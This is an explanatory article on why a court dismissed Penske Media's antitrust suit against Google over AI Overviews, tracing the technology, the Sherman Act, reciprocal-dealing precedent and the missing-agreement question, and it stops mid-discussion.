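# Why a missing agreement defeated Penske Media's antitrust suit over Google's AI Overviews

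## The dispute between Penske Media and Google, and the law it was brought under

*Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC* is an American antitrust case about what a search engine may do with the web pages it collects. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Variety*, *Billboard* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written answers, based on web pages including Penske's, that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Chegg, an education technology company, had brought a similar suit seven months earlier. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), he did so because the two companies' claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google.

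Only some of Penske's claims required an agreement. The distinction is hard to follow without knowing what Google took from publishers and what it gave them.

### How Google search and AI Overviews use web pages

Google answers search queries from a copy of the web that it made earlier. A program called Googlebot crawls the web, following links from site to site and collecting the titles, headings, text, images and links it finds. Google stores the results in an index, a database that holds copies of pages and pointers to their addresses. When someone types a query, ranking algorithms match it against the index, and Google lists the pages that fit best, each with a link and usually a line or two of preview text. The visits a website gets from clicks on those links are its search referral traffic.

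Google and the publisher pay each other nothing. Google earns money from advertisements on its results page, and the publisher earns money from visitors by showing them advertisements, selling subscriptions or taking a commission on purchases. In a 2020 blog post, Google called this arrangement a "fundamental fair exchange" with the web. Penske Media's *Complaint* (2025) builds on that phrase, alleging that Penske let Google crawl its sites only so that Google would send readers to them.

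AI Overviews use the same index for a different purpose. According to Penske Media, Google's system receives the user's question, finds and copies relevant material from the search index, adds that material to the question, and passes both to a large language model, which writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Training happens beforehand, when a developer runs a model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts missing words well. An article can therefore reach an AI Overview through grounding even if it was not in the model's training data, which mattered a good deal to publishers who wanted to opt out.

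Google introduced the feature in May 2023 as an experiment for volunteers. On 14 May 2024, it began rolling the feature out to everyone in the United States under the name AI Overviews. In 2025 it added AI Mode, which Penske Media describes as replacing the results list entirely with a written answer. One screenshot in Penske's complaint shows a search whose first ordinary result was an article from WWD, Penske's fashion trade daily. An AI Overview above that result paraphrased the same article, with no link to WWD until the user expanded the box.

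### What publishers could switch off

A publisher can block a crawler with robots.txt, a file on its website that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. If it blocks Googlebot, Google's crawler, Google has no copy of the pages to index, and the site drops out of search results. Google used the same crawl for its AI products, so blocking Googlebot removed a site from both AI Overviews and ordinary search. Penske got roughly half of its traffic from Google.

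Google did offer finer controls. In 2019, after the European Union passed a new copyright directive, Google introduced a "nosnippet" tag that lets publishers stop it from showing excerpts of a page. The tag also removes the preview text from the ordinary link, and Penske Media alleged that sites using it lost even more visits than sites that allowed excerpts. In September 2023, Google added Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt. Google presented it as a way for sites to choose whether their content would help improve its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) and Vertex AI, a service it sells to developers.

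Google-Extended did not cover Google Search, which includes AI Overviews. According to Penske Media, Google confirmed in the government's earlier antitrust case that it kept training its search models on pages whose owners had opted out through Google-Extended. Even a complete opt-out from training would not have been enough to keep a publisher's work out of AI Overviews, because a model can summarize a *Variety* story it has never seen if Google's system fetches the story from the index and includes it in the model's input.

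Penske had evidence that Google chose this arrangement deliberately. Internal documents from April 2024, public since the government's case, show Google staff weighing how much choice to give publishers and drawing a "hard red line" at an opt-out from grounding. They saw grounding as "evolving into a space for monetization." These passages are one side's selections from a large record, but Mehta had reached much the same view of publishers' practical position. In a September 2025 decision in the government's case, which Penske Media quoted at length, he described publishers as caught "between a rock and a hard place" and wrote that leaving Google's index was not "a tenable choice." The remaining dispute was over how antitrust law treats that position. Penske called it conditioning, which means making access to one thing depend on accepting or giving another.

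### The harm that Penske and Chegg alleged

Penske publishes more than 25 titles, employs nearly 800 people on the publishing side and has over 120 million visitors a month in the United States. Almost all of its search referral traffic came from Google. Penske Media alleged that AI Overviews hurt it in two ways: Google paid nothing for material that other AI companies license, and readers who found their answer on Google's page had less reason to visit Penske's. Press estimates put one such license, OpenAI's deal with the German publisher Axel Springer, in the tens of millions of dollars. Chegg's complaint, by Rao's account, also concerned lost traffic and revenue. The complaints were similar because the same legal team represented both companies, as The Fashion Law noted in *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search*.

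Penske alleged that by early 2025, about 20% of the searches that returned a link to one of its sites also produced an AI Overview. It also alleged that its affiliate revenue from search, the commissions on purchases readers make through its links, was more than a third below its peak by the end of 2024. The revenue decline is weak evidence of the effect of AI Overviews, because Google had opened them to the general public only in May 2024, and Penske did not date the peak or separate out other causes.

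Outside studies that Penske Media cited point the same way, with varying force:

- Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, studied click-through rates, the share of people shown a link who click it. In April 2025 it put the drop for the top ordinary result at up to 34.5% when an AI Overview was present.
- The Pew Research Center, in July 2025, compared Google users who encountered an AI summary with users who did not. Those who saw one were less likely to click through to another website and more likely to end their browsing session there.
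- Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for a great many sites, looked at its news-related customers in the Americas, Europe and Asia and saw referrals from Google declining from February 2025.

Pew's comparison is the most relevant, because it covers what people did on pages with and without a summary. It still leaves room for doubt, because people who want a quick fact may click less whatever Google shows them, and the marketing firm Semrush found that nearly 90% of the queries that trigger an AI Overview are requests for information. The Cloudflare decline is harder to attribute to any one product. Penske linked it to the broad rollout of AI Mode, but by Penske's own chronology Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025 and opened it to all American users only in May, after the decline had begun.

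Penske also cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that 60% of searches now end without a click to another site. An analysis of browsing data in 2024 had already put the share at nearly 60%, and in 2019 it was above half. Many people were staying on Google's page well before AI Overviews arrived, partly because of features such as Featured Snippets, the boxed excerpts that Google places above its links. Google denied that clicks to websites had declined generally. Its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, wrote in August 2025 that their volume was "relatively stable", but she published no supporting figures.

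Mehta could rule without settling any of these disagreements. He decided the case at a stage where a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so he could accept that AI Overviews had reduced Penske's readership and income. That assumption left open whether the loss came from something antitrust law forbids.

### The Sherman Act: joint conduct and conduct by one firm

Before Penske sued, publishers and authors had mostly fought AI companies with copyright law, and two such cases went badly for them in June 2025. A judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic had not broken the law by training its chatbot on copyrighted books, and a suit by authors against Meta failed a week later. Penske relied on an antitrust claim instead, as the journalism review CJR (2025) noted.

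Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only where there is an agreement, also called concerted action, which means a joint commitment by two or more parties. If two magazines settle on a common fee for licensing their archives to AI companies, section 1 applies. If one magazine raises its fee and the other sees this and raises its own, each has acted alone, and section 1 doesn't apply unless something more connects the two decisions. This is so even though customers pay the same price in both cases.

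Section 2 prohibits monopolizing a market or attempting to. One firm can violate it alone, so a plaintiff need not prove an agreement. The plaintiff must instead prove that the firm has monopoly power, or comes dangerously close to it in a case of attempt, and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, meaning conduct that shuts rivals out by something other than a better product or a lower price. A firm may lawfully become a monopoly by being good at what it does, and it remains generally free to choose with whom and on what terms it does business, with narrow exceptions. Google invoked this freedom, which lawyers discuss under the name "refusal to deal," against Penske.

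The law is stricter with joint conduct because competition plainly weakens when firms that ought to decide separately decide together. When a single firm acts aggressively, a judge may find it hard to tell exclusion from competition, and a mistaken ruling could punish the rivalry that antitrust law is meant to protect. A private company suing under either section, unlike the government, must also show antitrust standing. This means roughly that its own loss flows from the harm to competition it alleges and that it is a suitable party to sue over that harm.

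### Why the 2024 monopoly finding did not settle the case

Penske seemed to start with a large advantage. Mehta, the judge hearing its suit, had found in the government's case in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search services and in the text advertisements that run beside search results. He found that Google handled 89.2% of search queries in the United States, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. Penske cited his opinions throughout. Google appealed the monopoly finding on 16 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share*.

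Mehta's 2024 ruling, however, condemned a particular set of contracts. Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung, and the big wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their products, spending $26.3 billion in 2021 alone. Those contracts kept rival search engines from reaching users. The finding of illegality did not rest on Google's treatment of publishers. A plaintiff who can cite that ruling has gone a long way toward proving monopoly power in search, but still has to prove that the use of publishers' pages for AI Overviews is itself exclusionary or rests on an unlawful agreement.

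In the government's case, Mehta had already declined the Justice Department's request that he order Google to give publishers better ways of opting out. He wrote in September 2025, in the passage that Penske Media reproduced, that the proposal "does not fit the wrong" that came from Google's distribution contracts, and that the government had not developed the evidence for it. Penske could read this as an invitation to supply the evidence in its own case, but it could equally be a warning that the search monopoly and the publishers' troubles were legally separate issues.

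Penske was also suing as a supplier of content, whereas the 2024 finding concerned what Google offers to searchers and advertisers. To connect its claim to that finding, Penske argued that Google's monopoly over searchers makes it a monopsonist toward publishers, meaning a buyer with the market power to push the price paid to suppliers below the competitive level. Penske alleged that Google had pushed the price of publishers' content down to zero. The monopsony argument is plausible economics, but Mehta had not accepted it in 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he dismissed a suit by two newspaper publishers partly for lack of antitrust standing. Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, summed up the eventual result by saying that Google may have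 a search monopoly, but neither Penske nor Chegg made a compelling case that it was leveraging that monopoly.

### The test on a motion to dismiss, and Penske's six claims

The case never went to trial. Google filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a case at the outset because the facts alleged, even if true, would not amount to a violation. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out the test for such a motion. The judge accepts the plaintiff's well-pleaded allegations as true, reads them in the light most favorable to the plaintiff and draws reasonable inferences in its favor. The complaint survives if it states a plausible claim. The memorandum adds that antitrust plaintiffs face no stricter test than other plaintiffs.

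On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, but not its legal conclusions. Mehta therefore had to accept that Google used Penske's pages in AI Overviews and that Penske could not afford to leave Google's index, but not that these facts amounted to an agreement merely because Penske's lawyers used the word. Much of the briefing concerned whether the alleged agreement was a fact or a legal conclusion. When Google argued that it had never promised publishers any traffic, Penske Media replied that Google was disputing a factual allegation, which a defendant may not do at this stage.

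By then Penske was pressing six claims:

- Coercive reciprocal dealing: Google supplies search referral traffic only to publishers that also let it use their content for excerpts, AI training and grounding, and its market power leaves them no choice.
- Monopoly maintenance: by taking this content for free while rivals pay for it, Google protects its monopoly in search.
- Tying: Google supplies its search engine, the product people want, only together with AI Overviews.
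- Monopoly leveraging: Google uses its power in search to gain an advantage in a second market, online publishing.
- Attempted monopolization: Google is trying to add a monopoly in online publishing to the one it has in search.
- Unjust enrichment: Google has profited from Penske's work without paying, and fairness requires it to give up the gain.

The last of these comes from common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, and not from the Sherman Act. In its original complaint, Penske Media pleaded reciprocal dealing twice, once under section 1 and once under section 2, and brought its leveraging, monopolization and attempted monopolization claims under section 2 alone. Reciprocal dealing was still the center of the case. Penske put it first in both documents and described the conduct behind the monopoly maintenance claim as largely the same dealing.

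### From complaint to ruling

Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske followed on 12 September. Google first moved to dismiss Penske's case on 6 November, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*. Penske responded by amending its complaint to add the claim that Google ties AI Overviews to search, as MLex reported on 4 December in *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025).

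On 12 January 2026 Google moved to dismiss again, this time with prejudice, which would bar Penske from refiling the same claims. *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (MLex, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the publishers and their lawyers were "now on their fourth complaint," apparently counting Chegg's two along with Penske's, and had fixed none of the defects it had pointed out. Google also argued that a fall in clicks does not amount to coercion, tying or harm to competition. According to *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (The Fashion Law), Google's view was that Penske wanted antitrust law to protect an old business model from technical change. Penske filed its opposition on 12 February.

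Penske and Chegg both wanted to argue the motions in person. Mehta turned them down in an order calling oral argument "unnecessary" (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*), but a hearing took place anyway on 25 August 2026. It seemed to go well for the publishers. *Google's AI search built on 'backs of publishers,' US judge says* (May, 2026) reported the judge's remark that Google had been "vacuuming" up publisher content in a way that "seems really unfair," and his caution that product improvements are not "fully immune" from antitrust scrutiny. *Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"* (Montti, 2026) attributed the remark to the judge who had ruled Google a monopolist and placed it at the Penske hearing. Mehta dismissed the suit on 30 September (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

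## What the law of reciprocal dealing requires

Penske's leading claim rested on reciprocal dealing, an old and little-used doctrine. Federal enforcers used it in the 1960s to challenge large conglomerates, which own businesses in unrelated industries. The antitrust scholar John Newman told CJR that Penske was applying this "old-school theory" to a twenty-first-century monopoly. The decisions that shaped the doctrine concern dried onions, carbon dioxide, chicken feed and sugar beet seed. One came from the Supreme Court, and the rest came from trial courts and from federal appeals courts for other regions, whose rulings Mehta could find persuasive but did not have to follow.

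### Coercive and mutual dealing

In reciprocal dealing, two parties buy from and sell to each other, and one will buy only if the other buys in return. The Fifth Circuit's *Spartan Grain & Mill Company v. Ayers* (1978) gives the example of a food wholesaler that also sells goods used in food processing. The wholesaler might agree to buy a processor's products only if the processor gets its supplies from the wholesaler.

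Reciprocal dealing is coercive when one side's economic power leaves the other little choice. It is mutual when two firms of similar strength buy from each other because both gain sales. The Southern District of New York's *United States v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1966) condemned both kinds, since either can take business from a rival with a better or cheaper product. But for a private plaintiff, the difference can decide the case. In *Columbia Nitrogen Corporation v. Royster Company* (1971), a dispute between two companies in the fertilizer trade, the trial judge let the jury consider only the coercive theory, and the appeals court upheld him. By the Fifth Circuit's account, the appeals court held that companies of roughly equal strength that set up such a scheme together cannot collect treble damages (three times the loss) from each other. Penske therefore pleaded coercion.

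A plaintiff who sues over coercive reciprocal dealing under section 1 has to establish four things:

1. Each party supplies the other. Two distinct trades must run in opposite directions. The Ninth Circuit (1982), in *Betaseed v. U & I*, mentions an earlier suit against National Car Rental that failed because it involved only one product.
2. An agreement links the two trades. Companies that merely happen to buy from each other have not met this requirement.
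3. One party has market power in the trade it uses as a lever, enough to make the other accept terms it would otherwise turn down.
4. Competition suffers in the other trade, usually because the powerful party's rivals lose customers who would have preferred them. In some cases a court will presume this harm.

Penske Media's brief used a less demanding definition on the second point, taken from *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990), an Eleventh Circuit decision about the supply of medical equipment to patients in Florida. Under that definition, one party has enough market power to make another treat it better than a free market would, and the other "acts in conformity with the reciprocal arrangement." A publisher that leaves its site open to Google's crawler arguably does act in conformity. But the Eleventh Circuit granted a rehearing and vacated the opinion in 1992. Penske's own citation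 acknowledges this, adding that it was "on other grounds." A vacated opinion binds no court, whatever the grounds, although a judge may still borrow its reasoning.

### The harm to competition

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965) that reciprocity brings "an irrelevant and alien factor" into a buyer's choice between competing products. Consolidated owned food plants, wholesalers and grocery stores. In 1951 it bought Gentry, which made dehydrated onion and garlic and had about 32% of sales. Gentry and its main competitor, Basic Vegetable Products, together had almost 90%. Many of the food processors that sold to Consolidated also used dried onion and garlic, and Consolidated pressed them to buy from Gentry. Gentry's president admitted that Basic made the better product. Even so, Gentry's share of onion sales rose from 28% to 35% by 1958, although its share of garlic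 sales fell from 51% to 39%. The Court upheld an order that Consolidated give up Gentry.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but thought that the mere opportunity for reciprocity was not enough to condemn a merger. He looked at which processors had shifted purchases from Basic to Gentry. Consolidated had little leverage over famous brands such as Armour and Swift, and their purchases showed no pattern. Most of the smaller processors, which depended on wholesalers to get their goods into supermarkets, had shifted some of their buying to Gentry.

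Penske cited *Consolidated Foods*, but the decision supports its case less than the language suggests, because it concerned a merger. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which governed the case, prohibits mergers that will probably lessen competition, and the government need not prove that anyone agreed to trade reciprocally. The Federal Trade Commission had found that Gentry would gain sales from its connection with Consolidated even if Consolidated did nothing. A footnote quotes an economist who said reciprocal buying rests on each company's "expectation" that the other will buy in return. That is close to the publishers' position as Mehta later described it, but the footnote helped explain why a merger was dangerous and did not interpret the word "contract" in section 1. The Fifth Circuit thought the ruling had no clear implications outside mergers.

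### Market power and coercion

The chicken farmers in *Spartan Grain* seemed to have no choice, but they ultimately lost. They raised flocks in northeastern Georgia that laid eggs for hatching, and none would take on a flock without a guaranteed buyer for the eggs. In 1967 and 1968 the local industry collapsed and the guaranteed buyers disappeared. Spartan, a feed merchant, then offered flocks and promised to buy the eggs at about nine cents a dozen above the local spot price. In return, the farmers had to use only Spartan's feed, which cost $15 to $20 a ton more than comparable feed. Their only alternative was to stop producing, so they accepted. When Spartan later sued over unpaid feed bills, the farmers responded with antitrust claims. The trial judge ruled for them without hearing Spartan's evidence on liability.

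The Fifth Circuit reversed because nobody had shown why Spartan alone made such an offer. The court held that market power has to come from a firm's position relative to its competitors. If other feed companies could have made the same offer and chose not to, Spartan had taken a risk that they avoided, and the farmers' lack of alternatives did not prove power. A second jury found that competitors could have matched Spartan's guaranteed egg price, and the Eleventh Circuit ordered judgment for Spartan on that basis in *Spartan Grain & Mill Company v. Ayers* (1984). Penske had a much stronger case on this element, because Mehta had already found that Google had a monopoly in search.

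Market power was also an obstacle in the Third Circuit's *Brokerage Concepts v. U.S. Healthcare* (1998). Gary's, a pharmacy chain that insured its own employees, dropped Brokerage Concepts as administrator of its health plan and hired a company owned by U.S. Healthcare, an insurer. Gary's also wanted to join U.S. Healthcare's pharmacy network. Brokerage Concepts alleged that the insurer had made the switch a condition of joining, and a jury agreed. The Third Circuit set the antitrust verdict aside. *Revisiting Extortion and Market Power*, Casemine's commentary on the case, concludes that markets must be defined precisely. An insurer can have a great deal of leverage over one pharmacy and still compete with many other insurers for pharmacies' business.

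*Betaseed* comes closest to a case of plain coercion. U & I was the only sugar beet processor within reach of farmers in Washington State, because freight costs made it too expensive to ship the crop elsewhere. It also sold beet seed. Betaseed entered the seed market in 1972 and sold more each year. In 1975 U & I added a clause to its purchase contracts that obliged it to buy beets only if they were grown from two of its own seed varieties, or from other seed that had passed tests "satisfactory to the company." It began enforcing the clause in 1976 and never approved anyone else's seed under that contract. Farmers who had ordered all their seed from Betaseed canceled those orders, which were worth $287,675.

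U & I argued that it had not coerced anyone, because the clause left farmers free to plant any seed that met its standard. The Ninth Circuit looked at how the clause worked in practice. It held that a court may infer coercion when a firm has sufficient power and an appreciable number of customers have accepted burdensome terms. The judges contrasted U & I with Kentucky Fried Chicken, which also required its restaurants to use approved suppliers but had approved ten of them and had never refused a request to approve another. The court reversed a ruling in U & I's favor because the facts were in dispute and Betaseed was entitled to a trial, but it did not find U & I liable.

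### Automatic illegality or a weighing of effects

Some restraints, such as price fixing among competitors, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without asking what harm they did. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows a substantial harm to competition, the defendant then offers a justification, and the court decides whether the arrangement does more harm than good. Much of the argument over reciprocal dealing has been about which of these approaches courts should apply to it.

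Even under the per se rule for tying, which the Ninth Circuit extended to coercive reciprocity, a plaintiff must prove market power and a "not insubstantial" amount of affected trade. The required amount is modest, but some claims have failed to meet it. In *General Dynamics*, the government could quantify only $177,225 of reciprocal sales, and its claim about individual supply contracts failed. Penske Media cited a Supreme Court case in which $200,000 was enough.

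A defendant may also try to justify the arrangement. U & I said its contracts overpaid for beets with little sugar, so accepting Betaseed's seed would have been ruinous. Its finance officer put the potential loss at $2,791,692, while Betaseed's expert calculated that U & I would have gained $1,676,032 from beets grown from one of Betaseed's two varieties. Because the estimates differed so widely, the court could not resolve the defense without a trial. The per se rule only relieves the plaintiff of having to show specifically that competition suffered.

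The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for treating reciprocal dealing and tying alike. Under either one, customers stop choosing on price and quality, and competitors without the same leverage lose access to those customers. A newcomer may also have to enter two markets at once. *Reciprocity and the Private Plaintiff*, a law review article, argues the opposite about simpler cases. If a truck maker buys paint only from a supplier that buys its trucks, it is offering nothing that other truck makers couldn't offer too. The argument is weaker when one side is a monopolist, because competitors then cannot match the offer. The Fifth Circuit took a cautious middle position, reviewing *Spartan Grain* under the tying standard but warning that there was too little case law on reciprocity to support anything stricter.

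Google argued in its brief that courts had too little experience with coercive reciprocal dealing to presume that a new practice in a technology market was illegal. Penske Media replied that courts have ample experience with tying, which Google itself said is judged by the same standard, and that the choice of standard should wait until there was evidence. The appeals court above Mehta had given Google some support in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), when it declined to apply the per se rule to the tying of other software to an operating system. Penske also pleaded its claim under the rule of reason, so losing this argument would not have ended the case. But a section 1 plaintiff needs an agreement under either approach.

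### What counts as an agreement

Written terms are the simplest proof of an agreement. Spartan's farmers signed a series of contracts, and U & I put its seed clause in the purchase agreements it renewed with growers every year. In both cases the parties could still argue about how much pressure lay behind the written terms.

An agreement can also be tacit, and *General Dynamics* shows how a court finds one. General Dynamics, a defense contractor, bought about $500 million of goods a year from 80,000 suppliers. In 1957 it merged with Liquid Carbonic, the country's largest producer of carbon dioxide, and began using its purchases to win sales. Staff compiled books listing 4,000 suppliers and what each sold to General Dynamics. Salesmen then approached senior managers at those companies, avoiding the purchasing agents, who were trained to buy on price and quality. At Shell's Houston office,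 one salesman mentioned that General Dynamics had spent $630,000 with Shell the year before. The purchasing agent checked his records, said the figure was actually $744,000, and agreed that it far exceeded Shell's own purchases, which were under $20,000. Two weeks later Shell gave the salesman its order for dry ice, about 250,000 pounds a year. No one in that account stated a condition, but the judge counted the order as a reciprocal sale. He left it out of his total only because the record gave no price.

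The government wanted the judge to go further and infer agreements from statistics. Between 1960 and 1962, Liquid Carbonic's gas sales to companies in the program grew by 33%, against 7% for its gas sales overall. The judge accepted the figures and agreed that reciprocity explained the difference, but he refused to infer agreements from them. In reasoning quoted at length in the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Airco, Inc.* (1974), he wrote that Section 1 is "necessarily directed at bilateral arrangements." If a supplier decided by itself to buy Liquid Carbonic's products, hoping to "curry favor" or protect its existing sales, there would be no agreement, even if competitors lost just as much business. The government had to point to particular contracts with identifiable companies, or to conduct by those companies from which he could fairly infer a contract.

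This standard was hard to meet in *Airco*. Airco, which sold industrial gases and metals, had a "trade relations" manager who kept computer printouts of what it bought from and sold to its major partners. Its sales to four steel companies had risen by 33% to 80%. But the government produced no specific contract with any steel company, and the trade balances made coercion unlikely. In 1968, for example, Airco bought $61,000 of goods from National Steel and sold it $2.3 million. The judge found no agreement with the steel companies. *Airco* and *General Dynamics* were both decided on trial evidence, whereas Penske had only to allege facts that made an agreement plausible. The two cases still show what facts Penske needed to allege.

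Accepting terms under pressure can still count as an agreement under section 1. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), dealers in the Midas muffler chain sued over restrictive terms in their franchise agreements. The Supreme Court said that a dealer could allege a combination between Midas and himself from the day he "unwillingly complied" with those terms. *Systemcare v. Wang Laboratories* (1997) applied the same idea to tying, in a case where a computer maker allegedly sold its software support only together with hardware maintenance. The full Tenth Circuit held that a contract between buyer and seller satisfies the agreement requirement even when the seller has coerced the buyer into accepting the tie. These decisions make sense for a statute meant to protect people from such terms, because if reluctance canceled an agreement, the most powerful firms would be the hardest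 to sue under section 1.

*United States v. Colgate* (1919) limits what counts as an agreement. Colgate told its dealers what prices to charge and stopped supplying those who charged less. The Supreme Court read the indictment as alleging no agreement with the dealers. It held that a manufacturer without a purpose to monopolize may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, and then refuse. A dealer who keeps to the announced price has made his own decision. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court added that showing an agreement takes more than a dealer's conforming to a suggested price. The dealer must also have communicated acceptance, and the manufacturer must have sought it.

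The coerced-acceptance cases are consistent with *Colgate*, though the distinction is thin. The muffler dealers and Wang's customers had contracts containing the terms they objected to. Colgate's dealers had bought soap, and the Court did not read the indictment as alleging that they had promised anything about the resale price. Coercion can therefore explain why someone agreed, but a plaintiff still has to show acceptance. Without a negotiated contract, a plaintiff in Penske's position has to point to its own conduct that amounts to acceptance.

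### An example: peas and seed

Suppose one freezing plant buys nearly all the peas grown in a valley and also sells pea seed. A farmer there harvests 1,000 tons a year and needs 40 tons of seed. The plant pays $300 a ton for peas, but under its contract, it buys only from farmers who plant its seed, which costs $2,000 a ton. An independent merchant sells equally good seed for $1,500. If the farmer sold to the next nearest plant, he would receive only $220 a ton after paying for transport.

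| | Accept the plant's condition | Sell to the distant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Income from peas | $300,000 | $220,000 |
| Cost of seed | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Remainder | $220,000 | $160,000 |

The farmer signs, overpaying for seed by $20,000, because refusing would leave him $60,000 worse off. The plant's power depends on the distance to its competitor. If another buyer offered him more than $280 a ton after transport, he would do better to sell there than accept the condition. If the valley has fifty such farms and 45 of them sign, the merchant loses $2.7 million of a possible $3 million in annual sales, despite charging less. All four elements are present, and the contract contains the agreement.

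In another version of this example, the contract contains no condition, and the plant never communicates one in any other way. It pays every farmer $300 a ton whatever seed he uses. This farmer buys the plant's seed anyway because he thinks a loyal customer will be treated better in a bad year. The same sums change hands, including his $20,000 overpayment, and the merchant loses the same sale. But the farmer made his own decision in the hope of favor, as the suppliers in *General Dynamics* might have done, so a claim under section 1 fails.

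The case would be harder if the plant posted a sign at its gate that read "We buy only from farmers who plant our seed." Suppose the contract still does not mention seed, and the farmer plants the required seed without discussing it with anyone. His lawyer would cite *Perma Life* and argue that he accepted the condition when he delivered his peas. The plant's lawyer would cite *Colgate* and argue that the plant announced a policy and the farmer chose to follow it.

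## How the court concluded that Google and publishers had no agreement

Penske had no signed contract to show, so it relied on the two companies' conduct and Google's public statements. Google decided how it would use the pages it crawled, and Penske kept its sites open. Mehta dismissed the reciprocal dealing claims because, in his view, Google had not committed itself even to its own side of the trade. This account of his reasoning relies on press reports that quote the ruling, Madhavi Singh's published analysis and the parties' filings, not on the text of the opinion.

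### Penske's "fundamental fair exchange"

Penske Media argued in its opposition brief that before AI Overviews, Google and publishers had a "simple deal" in which publishers allowed crawling in return for readers. In its original complaint, Penske Media (2025) described this as a kind of sale. It wrote that a search engine gives users results in exchange for their attention and charges advertisers to reach those users. The search engine also turns the users' attention into visits, which it "sells" to publishers, who "pay" for them with their pages. Penske itself put both verbs in quotation marks. Since no money changed hands, Penske had to show in some other way that Google supplied the visits in return for the pages.

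The complaint gives an example from July 2025. The day after Ozzy Osbourne died, *Rolling Stone* published a writer's recollections of him, and a Google search for "The Real Ozzy Osbourne" listed the article at the top of the ordinary results. Readers could open it for free, and *Rolling Stone* earned money by showing them advertisements. Google had indexed 6.7 million of Penske's web addresses, too many to negotiate one by one, so any deal would have had to be a standing one that covered everything Penske published.

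Penske's main evidence for a standing deal was Google's own statements. A 2020 Google blog post described a "fundamental fair exchange" in which Google crawls, indexes and links to websites, and the websites "gain free traffic from users interested in what they have to offer." Google also said it supported a healthy ecosystem by "sending visitors to websites small and large." On an earnings call in July 2023, its parent company promised to keep favoring approaches that "send valuable traffic." Google's guidance for site owners recommends helpful, reliable content that will "perform well on Google Search." Penske summarized this as a claim that good content is "rewarded with search traffic."

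Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, added later examples, including a June 2025 podcast interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that sending people to the human-created web would be "a core design principle" of AI Mode. The publication found it odd that Google's lawyers denied an understanding that the company had publicly described for two decades.

The 2020 post is the strongest of this evidence, because Google used the word "exchange" and listed what each side gets. But Google also called the traffic "free," which fits poorly with the claim that publishers gave something in return for it. The other statements describe Google's aims. A company can tell the public that it intends to favor sending traffic and later change its mind without breaking a promise to anyone in particular. Penske also quoted a Microsoft executive who wrote in February 2026 that the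 open web rested on an "implicit value exchange." That supports Penske's claim that the industry saw the relationship as an exchange, though by calling it "implicit" the executive conceded that nobody had spelled out the terms.

Penske then argued that Google had forced a change in the terms by threatening to withhold traffic unless publishers also let it use their pages for its AI products. Penske quoted the head of the magazine publisher People Inc., who said that Google's use of one crawler for search and AI made it "unblockable." In a competitive market, Penske argued, a publisher could drop a search engine that made such a demand and get its readers from another. To show that the content had a price, Penske pointed to AI companies that had no search monopoly and were paying for licenses.

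Penske's language made its claim harder to follow. Its brief opened by saying that Google had "shattered the longstanding bargain" and that the old deal "no longer holds." Those complaints would be natural in a suit for breach of contract, but a plaintiff alleging reciprocal dealing must show that an agreement exists and is unlawful. Penske objected to a new arrangement that also required it to supply content for AI, not to the original trade of search listings for readers. The old bargain therefore mattered mainly as what Search Engine Journal called the "baseline" from which Google had departed.

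### Google's answer

Google denied from the start that it had an agreement with publishers. *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Google's position in November was that neither Penske nor Chegg had alleged even a "prerequisite agreement." In its January motion, as The Fashion Law described it, Google said that it neither sells nor guarantees search traffic. It argued that visits result from users' independent decisions to click on links, and that there can be no reciprocity without a transaction between Google and the publisher.

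In its March 2026 reply brief, Google accused Penske of relying on "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain' that apparently forbids Google from innovating" whenever an improvement to search would reduce Penske's traffic, according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026).

The line is effective, but it conflates whether a bargain existed with how much traffic that bargain entitled Penske to. A reciprocal dealing claim requires only the bargain, so Penske did not have to prove that Google had promised to keep its traffic steady, although it invited the objection by complaining so strongly about a broken deal.

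The objection also exposed a real difficulty, because the public statements that Penske collected give no basis for deciding how much traffic Google had agreed to send. Suppose a *Variety* article appears in the results of 10,000 searches a month and 3% of those searches lead to a click, which brings it 300 visits. Google then puts an AI Overview above the link, and the share falls to 2%, or 200 visits. Google has broken its word if it had agreed to send as many readers as before, but not if it had agreed only to send some. Since nobody can say what the promise required, a judge has reason to doubt that anyone made it.

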